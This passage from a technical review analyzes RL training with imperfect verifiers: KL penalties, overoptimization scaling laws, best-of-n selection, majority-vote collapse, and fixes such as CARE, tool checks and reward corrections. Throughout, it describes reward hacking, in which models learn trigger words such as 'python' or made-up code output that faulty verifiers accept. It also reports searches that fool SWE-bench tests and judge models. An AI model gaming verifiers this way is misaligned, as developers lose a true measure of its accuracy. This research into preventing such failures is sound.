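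| 0.5 | 65% | 31% | 34 |
| 0.2 | 97% | 53% | 45 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 83% | 17 |
| 0.05 | 100% | 99% | 1 |

These figures, like those for the exploitable error below, come from the formula rather than experiments and leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

At β = 0.05, the errors do almost no harm. As the penalty weakens from 1 to 0.2, the model with the perfect verifier improves first, and the gap between the two models triples. The model trained with random errors catches up only when β falls below 0.2. Two experimenters could therefore both increase the optimization pressure and reach opposite conclusions about random errors, depending on the penalty they started with.

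Rad and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their law of motion. They add the penalty as a second force and find exactly one resting point p*, where p is the share of wrong responses:

β · [L(p_ref) − L(p*)] = η · C · J/σ(p*) · p*(1 − p*)

L(p) is the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)), p_ref is the starting model's share of wrong responses, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and C depends on the number of ways the model can be right or wrong. If J is positive, the model's accuracy settles above its starting level. If J is zero, accuracy stays the same, and if J is negative, it settles below its starting level, though even a weak penalty keeps it from reaching zero.

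A lower J puts the resting point closer to the start. For example, if the penalty would let a perfect verifier bring the model from 20% to 99.5% accuracy, the equation gives 93% for a verifier with 35% errors of each kind, which also has a J of 0.3. With a penalty ten times weaker, the model would reach 99.99% with the perfect verifier and 99.0% with the other.

The harm from the errors again disappears as the penalty weakens, but more slowly than in the table, because the factor p*(1 − p*) reduces the reward's effect once wrong responses are rare. Rad and colleagues set the penalty to zero in their experiments, so they didn't test this predicted ceiling. The large losses that El Mansouri and colleagues measured under a penalty are consistent with the prediction, though their unusual setup without clipping accounts for some of those losses.

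### An exploitable error on a hard problem

Now suppose the model solves a hard problem in 0.01% of its attempts, and in another 0.1% it produces a kind of wrong response that the verifier always accepts. On an easy problem, the model is right half the time and produces the same kind of wrong response in 0.1% of its attempts. The verifier makes no other mistakes.

| β | Exploit, hard problem | Correct, hard problem | Correct, hard problem, perfect verifier | Exploit, easy problem |
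|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.18% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 0.20% |
| 0.1 | 87% | 8.7% | 69% | 0.20% |
| 0.05 | 91% | 9.1% | 100% | 0.20% |

As with the near misses in the earlier tolerant-verifier example, the ratio between accepted responses never changes, so on the hard problem the exploit stays ten times as common as the correct answer at every penalty. Under a strong penalty this hardly matters, because both are rare. Once the penalty is weak enough for the model to learn the skill with a perfect verifier, the exploit makes up most of the responses, and the loss grows from 0.2 points at β = 0.2 to 60 points at β = 0.1. On the easy problem, correct answers outnumber the exploit 500 to one throughout.

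A KL penalty can't solve this on its own. If a type of response has a starting probability of r, a policy that always gives it has a KL divergence of at least log(1/r) nats from the starting model. That is 1.6 nats for a skill the model shows 20% of the time, 6.9 for the exploit and 9.2 for the correct answer to the hard problem. A limit of 5 nats would let the model perfect the common skill but not adopt the exploit entirely. On the hard problem, any limit loose enough for the model to perfect the correct answer also leaves room for the exploit.

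Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, would initially make the reward gap about 30 times larger, because only 0.11% of the starting responses to the hard problem earn a reward. The exploit could then spread under a much stronger penalty than the table indicates.

The formula can overestimate accuracy after training. If the verifier accepts a larger share of the starting model's correct responses than of its wrong ones, the formula never predicts that accuracy will fall below its starting level. But the accuracy of the base models that Egashira and colleagues trained to exploit "python" fell from about 20% to 2% or less, although J was positive at the start.

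Without a penalty, every policy that always earns the reward maximizes the objective, and which one the model reaches depends on the course of training. Gradient updates also change patterns that many responses share, such as answering in code, while the formula adjusts each response separately. The formula is therefore a better guide to which errors grow under optimization pressure than to how much accuracy remains.

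### Measured laws of overoptimization

Gao and colleagues measured the effect of optimization pressure on reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices, and optimized GPT-3 models against the smaller models' scores, which are the proxy reward.

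As the pressure increased, the true reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the true reward:

- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constant a describes the initial gain and b the later decline. Both depend on the reward model and the method. The gain peaks where the derivative is zero, at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. The formulas also imply that the entire gain is gone at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. If d grows in proportion to the number of steps, as it roughly did without a penalty, a run that peaks at step 1,000 would return to its starting level around step 2,700.

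Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the decline was weaker. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance.

They also varied the KL penalty while keeping the reward model fixed. The true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty. The penalty therefore worked like stopping the run early. It limited how far the policy moved but did not make the reward errors less harmful at a given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to other training settings.

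Their explanation distinguishes two sources of error, which correspond to the two calculations above. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects responses whose noise happens to be high. The true reward then rises less than the proxy (half as much if noise and true reward have equal variance), but it never falls. It falls only if the proxy fails on unusual responses. For example, a reward model might have learned that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to failures of this kind.

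Later work confirmed the rise and fall but left the exact curve less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgments as the true reward, the formula for reinforcement learning fit well, but a quadratic curve in d, the same form as the best-of-n formula, fit about equally well. Those data are therefore not enough to distinguish the two shapes.

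Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had varied without finding a clear law. They model the true rewards of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a policy moves at most K nats and the reward model learned from M comparisons, the gain in true reward is at most

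σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit on K explains why early gains grow with the square root of the divergence. The limit on M means that the useful distance grows only with the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats, and moving further than the data support risks overoptimization.

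To test this, they took the true rewards from a 70-billion-parameter reward model and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak true reward followed √(log M), which explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no added noise. For the smallest proxy, log M fit almost equally well. The relationship still held, with a slightly looser fit, when they added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels.

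This tolerance of wrong labels doesn't transfer directly to RLVR. A reward model averages over many comparisons before its scores are used to train a policy, whereas a noisy verifier's errors go directly into the policy's reward. Aouad and colleagues also reweighted or selected existing responses instead of training a policy, so they didn't test how a policy behaves when it can learn to write new kinds of responses.

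The shape of the curve may differ for pass/fail verifiers too. The policy can keep moving under a reward model because a higher score is always possible. Once every response passes a pass/fail verifier, as nearly happened with the 10% tolerance, the reward provides no further training signal, so accuracy can level off instead of falling.

### Selecting among more responses

Selection among responses isolates pressure from training, because the model stays the same and only the number of candidates grows. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, analyze two versions of it for verifiers that give each response a score. Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring response. Rejection sampling draws responses until one exceeds a threshold, and with a pass rate of π, its accuracy is

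TPR·π / (TPR·π + FPR·(1 − π))

A stricter threshold means more pressure, since the model has to write more responses before one passes. As the threshold rises, the true-positive and false-positive rates usually both approach zero. The ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate then approaches s, the slope at the origin of the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the first rate against the second. The accuracy approaches sπ/(sπ + 1 − π), and best-of-n approaches the same limit. The limit is 100% only if some correct responses score higher than every wrong one.

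Difficulty also has a large effect here. With s = 10, the limit is 71% for a problem with a pass rate of 20% but only 9% for one with a pass rate of 1%. Reaching 90% requires an s of 36 on the easier problem and 891 on the harder one.

Tests with only a few responses per problem don't reveal this ratio. Choosing the better-scoring of two responses instead of generating just one raises accuracy by π(1 − π)(2A − 1), where π is the accuracy of a single response and A is the chance that a correct response outscores a wrong one. A depends on the verifier's scores for all responses, while the accuracy approached as the number of responses grows depends only on the highest scores. Dorner and colleagues prove that results up to any finite number of responses are compatible with an eventual accuracy of either 0% or 100%. If a higher score always means a response is more likely to be correct, accuracy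 can't fall as responses are added, but it may still stop improving at any point.

In best-of-n experiments, Qwen3-1.7B answered mathematics questions and other models, called verifiers, scored the answers. On one GSM8K question, accuracy was nearly identical across verifiers with up to three responses and then diverged. Over the whole GSM8K test set, verifiers with 4 and 32 billion parameters did equally well with few samples, but their results diverged as the number of samples increased.

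A worked example shows how misleading a small test can be. Suppose the model is right 20% of the time and a judge always ranks correct responses above ordinary wrong ones. Suppose also that one response in a thousand is wrong in a particular way that earns the judge's highest score.

| Responses compared | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the chosen response | 20% | 59% | 96% | 94% | 77% | 36% |

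With 16 responses, the judge seems nearly perfect. With 1,024, it usually encounters at least one of the special responses and picks it.

The number of attempts also affects how many errors an attacker finds in real verifiers. Gupta and Joshi report that the search beat the tests on 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks, but on only 18.4% when limited to a single attempt. For judge models, a search through a judge's own likely outputs found tokens that pushed the false-positive rate above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. More realistic tokens raised it to at most 58%. A false-positive rate measured on ordinary responses can therefore be far lower than the rate an attacker could reach by searching.

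*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that the loss from selecting responses with an imperfect verifier depends on the generator's coverage as well as on the verifier's ROC curve, so even the best verifier can't select a good response that the model hardly ever writes. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* studies verifiers that assess unfinished solutions and guide the next step. Because each choice affects what follows, errors that look harmless at a single step can build up into complete failure over a long solution.

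Dorner and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning might face the same limit as rejection sampling. They prove that as β approaches zero, the best policy for a pass/fail reward converges to the distribution that rejection sampling produces. In the hard-problem example, accuracy approaches 9.1% in this limit.

The models that learned to exploit "python" finished far below that limit. Training can in theory also finish far above it if random errors are drawn anew for each response, because the errors average out over many updates. Rejection sampling checks each response only once, so a verifier that accepts 35% of wrong responses and rejects 35% of correct ones would raise accuracy from 20% to only 32%, while the penalized optimum approaches 100%.

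### Changing the settings while the reward stays the same

The theory suggests that, with a fixed reward, different settings should change when training fails but not how it fails. Most of the evidence on majority-vote and confidence rewards fits this. He and colleagues found that the settings they tuned mostly changed when training collapsed, not whether it did. They attribute the timing more to the starting model than to such engineering choices.

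A strong enough penalty can prevent collapse, since it can hold the model arbitrarily close to its starting point. But a penalty that stops a wrong majority at 53.8%, as in the earlier example of repeated voting, would also stop an equally common correct majority there, so the added stability would limit how much the model could improve. The sweep by He and colleagues is evidence that moderate penalties don't avoid this trade-off for self-generated rewards, but it doesn't rule out stronger ones.

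The effect of optimization pressure also depends on which parts of the response it acts on. Ye and colleagues kept majority-vote training stable by making smaller updates to answer tokens, which reduced the pressure only where the shared wrong answer would have formed. Among these experiments, this is the clearest case of a setting determining whether collapse occurred within the run.

Stronger optimization pressure doesn't always speed up an exploit either. In experiments by Wang, Hao and colleagues, a larger bonus didn't make the hard-to-produce format spread faster.

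None of these studies includes a comparable sweep of penalty strengths with random errors. Rad and colleagues trained without a penalty and El Mansouri and colleagues with one, but they also used different models, tasks and versions of the algorithm. To test the predicted rise and fall of the gap, researchers would have to train one model with the same random errors at several penalty strengths, with a clean run at each. Each run would also have to last until its accuracy settled, because a weaker penalty lets the model move further, and a noisy run then takes longer to settle.

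## How much correct reward is enough to keep training on course

A run may stall or collapse because of faulty rewards, the learning rate, or too many training steps. Adding some correct rewards and changing nothing else helps to distinguish these causes. If a little correct reward rescues the run, its absence was part of the cause. The amount needed also indicates how much damage the errors do. For errors that cause a plateau, using a correct verifier on one training step in ten has been enough. Correct labels for a fifth of the problems have rescued some runs and made no difference to others, depending on which problems had them.

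### Alternating between a faulty and a correct verifier

In some of their 500-step runs on decimal sums, Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. With errors that normally cause a plateau, using the perfect verifier on one step in ten (50 steps in all) mostly turned the plateau into a delay. With an error that causes collapse, using it that often only slowed the collapse slightly, and preventing the collapse took a perfect verifier on every second step.

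In most cases the model still learned the trigger, and the faulty verifier's false-positive rate still rose to 1. A small example shows why. Suppose the trigger is a word and the model gets 60% of sums right when it works them out. Its average reward depends on how it answers and which verifier is in use:

| Way of answering | Faulty verifier | Perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Works out the sum | 0.6 | 0.6 |
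| Uses the trigger and makes up an answer | 1.0 | 0 |
| Works out the sum and adds the trigger | 1.0 | 0.6 |

A response that works out the sum and adds the trigger earns at least as much reward as any other response under either verifier, so training moves toward such responses whatever the mix of verifiers. The perfect verifier doesn't penalize the trigger itself, because a correct answer earns the same reward with or without it. Once every response contains the trigger, the faulty verifier rewards them all equally, so every advantage is zero and steps that use it no longer change the model. Only the steps that use the perfect verifier still teach the model, and they teach it arithmetic. This explains how one step in ten with the perfect verifier can be enough.

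Preventing collapse takes a larger share of correct reward because the model doesn't start with a way to combine the trigger with a correct solution. Averaged over both verifiers, the made-up code output that "python" encouraged earns 0.9 when one step in ten uses correct reward, and 0.5 when every second step does. Working out the sum therefore earns more only once the model gets more than 90% of sums right at the lower share of correct reward, or more than 50% at the higher share. Both models started at about 20%, and 50% is much easier to reach before the trigger takes over.

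The earlier runs in which "python" earned the reward only 80% or 50% of the time avoided full collapse, which fits the same scale. Egashira and colleagues also found that results for the tolerance rule and "Certainly" improved as the verifier accepted fewer of the wrong answers.

### Buying correct labels for some of the problems

Majority-vote training uses no answer key, but a developer could pay for correct answers to some of the problems. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a limited number of correct labels would help. The researchers trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on the roughly 17,000 DAPO mathematics problems for two epochs, or about 540 steps, without a KL penalty.

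With votes alone, training collapsed after early gains, as in other majority-vote runs. In another run, Wang and colleagues checked each vote against the answer key and left out the problems on which the vote was wrong, and training remained stable. The votes had already supplied every correct label used in that run, so the wrong labels must have caused the collapse, not a shortage of correct ones. This filtering isn't a practical remedy, however, because it requires the answer to every problem.

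They then replaced the votes on 20% of the problems with correct labels. To choose the problems, they compared the advantages that the eight responses would get under each label:

s = ‖A − Ã‖

A lists the advantages under the correct label, Ã lists those under the vote, and s is the distance between the two lists (the square root of the summed squared differences). In one of their examples, two responses give the answer 3, which the vote selects, and one gives the correct answer, 6. Under the vote, the two responses ending in 3 each have an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. Under the correct label, the response ending in 6 has an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38, so s is 4.41.

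Applying the definition to other groups of eight shows which problems the rule favors:

| Responses with the wrong majority answer | Responses with the correct answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 3 | 5.7 |

A problem scores highest when the model is split between a common wrong answer and a less common correct one. The score is zero when the vote is right. It is also zero when all eight responses give the same wrong answer, because they all receive the same reward under either the voted label or the correct one, and neither label changes the model.

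Correct labels for the highest-scoring 20% of problems largely prevented the collapse. Correct labels for a random 20% didn't, even though Wang and colleagues drew those problems only from ones with wrong votes. Choosing the problems with the most varied answers, or the responses to which the model assigned the lowest probability, also failed to prevent it.

This rule can't guide purchases in practice because computing the score requires the correct answer. Wang and colleagues developed CARE, which uses two small neural networks to make predictions from the model's internal states, the lengths of its responses and the spread of its answers. The first network picks the votes most likely to be right, and CARE trains on those. The second predicts the score for the remaining problems, and CARE buys labels for the top 20% and discards the rest.

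The table shows average accuracy in percent on six mathematics benchmarks and on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The logic runs lasted only about 210 steps and used a weak KL penalty.

| Model and task | Before | Votes only | Random 20% bought | Top-scoring 20% bought | CARE | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, mathematics | 14.9 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 22.8 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
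| 4B, mathematics | 14.7 | 32.0 | 32.2 | 35.0 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| 8B, mathematics | 25.4 | 36.5 | 35.5 | 39.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| 1.7B, logic | 0.8 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 14.7 | 21.0 | 20.9 |
| 4B, logic | 4.5 | 26.3 | 29.6 | 71.4 | 85.3 | 90.2 |
| 8B, logic | 12.4 | 9.4 | 10.5 | 82.9 | 91.0 | 92.7 |

Wang and colleagues tried to score each run at its best checkpoint, so the scores probably understate the damage from late collapses. Choosing the right problems still clearly mattered on the logic puzzles. With the 8-billion-parameter model, a random fifth of the labels left accuracy below its starting level, while the top-scoring fifth raised it by 70 points. In mathematics the benefit was smaller, and the smallest model didn't benefit at all from the top-scoring labels.

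CARE did better than the exact rule in every row, although it had to guess the scores. This is probably because it discards most of the doubtful votes, whereas the exact rule was combined with votes on the other 80% of problems. A comparison in mathematics supports this explanation. For all four ways of choosing problems, training on the bought labels alone worked better than adding the votes, so a small set of correct labels doesn't cancel out a large set containing many wrong ones. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic, CARE used no votes at all and still matched training with every label correct.

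Wang and colleagues varied the share of correct labels CARE obtained only with the smallest model in mathematics. CARE matched training on fully correct labels when it obtained 40% of them and did slightly better at 80%. Having fewer correct labels shouldn't beat having them all, so the advantage at 80% may be due to chance or to the way CARE weights its training examples.

### Checking votes with tools and proofs

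A program can also supply evidence that doesn't come from the model's own answers. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) used a second language model to turn each response into a short Python program. A response counts as verified if the program's output matches its final answer. Verified responses get more votes, five in the best setting, while all others get one.

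Suppose 30 of 64 responses give the same wrong answer and 12 give the correct one. The program confirms 2 of the 30 and 8 of the 12, and each confirmed response counts as five votes. The wrong answer gets 28 + 10 = 38 votes and the correct one gets 4 + 40 = 44. The weighting therefore changes the label to the correct answer, even though more responses give the wrong one.

On AIME 2024, this raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.8% with ordinary voting to 20.8%, even though only 39% of the responses the check confirmed were correct. The check confirmed about half of all correct responses, and its overall accuracy was 73%. Together, these figures imply a J of about 0.3. A weak check can evidently help if its mistakes differ from the model's. Liao and colleagues found that counting only the verified responses was less reliable than giving them extra votes, because the check wrongly excluded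 many correct answers. The labels became less stable than with ordinary voting when the verifier was a half-billion-parameter model that could barely write code.

The stage at which the tool was used also mattered. When the model could run code while solving the problems, with ordinary voting on the results, its performance got worse. Liao and colleagues suggest that failed or badly written code added new errors to the votes.

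The check helped more on harder problems, but the gain in points leveled off at the middle difficulty level. On the two easiest levels of MATH-500 it added 0.2 points over ordinary voting, and on the three hardest it added 2.0 to 2.3. Liao and colleagues emphasize that the relative gain keeps growing with difficulty, but that's because ordinary voting scores lower on harder problems.

A separate experiment used logic puzzles with two characters and a solver that checks whether an answer is consistent with the puzzle. Ordinary voting lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while votes weighted by the solver raised it to 78.5%. The solver's check is close to the full definition of a correct answer, so it provided much more correct reward than the Python check did.

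None of these results includes a run with the correct labels, so they don't show how much of the performance lost to wrong votes the checks recovered. They also come from test-time training on small sets of questions, where majority voting rarely collapses.

Formal proof is a stricter check. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that translates an answer into a formal statement and then tries to prove it. Its precision was 84.5%, so about one in six accepted answers was wrong. A proof checker such as Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the original problem. The precision figure measures the system's verdicts, not the performance of a model trained on them.

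### Correcting rewards for known error rates

If developers know how often a verifier errs, they can adjust its rewards without obtaining any new correct ones. The backward correction that Cai and colleagues use subtracts the false-positive rate from the observed reward r and divides by J:

corrected reward = (r − FPR) / J

With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, J is 0.7, so a reward of 1 becomes 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.14. A correct response gets 1.29 with probability 0.8 and −0.14 with probability 0.2, which averages to 1. A wrong response gets 1.29 with probability 0.1 and −0.14 with probability 0.9, which averages to 0. On average, the corrected rewards therefore equal those of a perfect verifier.

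The price is a larger spread around the average. This table assumes equal rates of false positives and false negatives:

| Errors of each kind | J | A reward of 1 becomes | A reward of 0 becomes | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.13 | −0.13 | 0.14 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.44 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.3 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 3.00 | −2.00 | 6.0 |

Estimating the true reward with a given precision takes about 43 times as many responses when J is 0.2 as when it is 0.8. Mistakes in the estimated error rates also matter more as J shrinks. Cai and colleagues found that the correction still worked well when they understated the error rates, but results got worse as they overstated them.

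Standard GRPO cancels the correction when it standardizes rewards within a group, so the corrected rewards 1.29, −0.14, −0.14, −0.14 give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0, 0. Cai and colleagues therefore scale the corrected rewards by a fixed or slowly changing number instead.

The remaining effect is a push 1/J times as strong, so Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate. Without a KL penalty, a higher learning rate would do the same thing. When there is a penalty, the correction also restores the balance between the reward and the pull toward the starting model. In the earlier example with β = 0.2 and J = 0.3, it would in theory raise the best achievable accuracy from 53% back to 97%.

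Cai and colleagues also tested a forward correction, which needs only the false-negative rate (FNR) and doesn't divide by J. It weights each rewarded response by FNR and each unrewarded one by FNR − 1, or +0.2 and −0.8 in the example. Correct responses then have an average weight of 0 and wrong ones −0.7, so on average training pushes only against wrong responses. With random errors of 10% and 20%, both corrections brought performance close to that of a run with error-free rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues likewise estimate how often rewards are flipped and correct for it, and report gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming with realistic reward models.

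With a real rule-based checker, Cai and colleagues used a small language model to recheck some rejected answers and estimate the checker's false-negative rate. The forward correction then raised average scores by 1.4 to 2.4 points across four models, compared with the checker alone. Using the rechecked verdicts directly as rewards, without the correction, lowered the average for three of the four models, so adding rewards from an imperfect source does not necessarily add correct reward.

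A correction can't repair labels that match the model's own mistakes. Suppose half the answer keys are wrong, and 30% of the wrong responses to those problems match the wrong key. If wrong responses are equally common on both halves, the verifier has 50% false negatives and 15% false positives overall, so J is 0.35. The correction turns a reward of 1 into 2.43 and a reward of 0 into −0.43 on every problem. On a problem with a wrong key, a mistake that matches the key gets 2.43 and the correct answer gets −0.43, so the mistake still earns more, and the gap is almost three times as wide as before. This would explain why a correction with the known error rate failed in Zhu and Kang's experiment.

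Both corrections helped when Cai and colleagues studied format-dependent errors, but even with those errors, the rewards still favored correct answers within every format. The corrected runs also left out the division by the group's standard deviation, which may account for some of the improvement. A run without that division but with uncorrected rewards would show how much.

### Timing, difficulty and longer runs

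A correct reward does more good before a collapse than after it. At the starting pass rate of 20%, about 38 of the 64 groups in each of Egashira and colleagues' training steps contain both correct and wrong responses, so a perfect verifier can provide a training signal. After Qwen's pass rate collapses to 0.6%, only one or two groups per step are mixed in this way. Fifty correct steps at the start of training might therefore achieve more than fifty spread over the run, or they might only delay the collapse until they ended. Egashira and colleagues tested correct steps only at regular intervals.

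Harder tasks should need more correct reward for the same reason. At a pass rate of 1%, two or three groups in 64 contain a correct response, about a fifteenth as many as at 20%. If one step in ten used the correct reward, those steps would then provide very little to learn from, while a common trigger would still be rewarded on all the others. Egashira and colleagues used only one level of difficulty, so they couldn't test this. Liao and colleagues reported results by difficulty but used the same check throughout and trained on all levels together. Wang and colleagues used two tasks, but these differed in subject, training length and KL penalty as well as difficulty.

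These studies also did not repeat any dose at a second training length, so it is unclear whether the successful doses prevented collapse or postponed it. With the most stable settings He and colleagues found, majority-vote training lasted until around step 1,000, well beyond the 540 steps Wang and colleagues used for mathematics.
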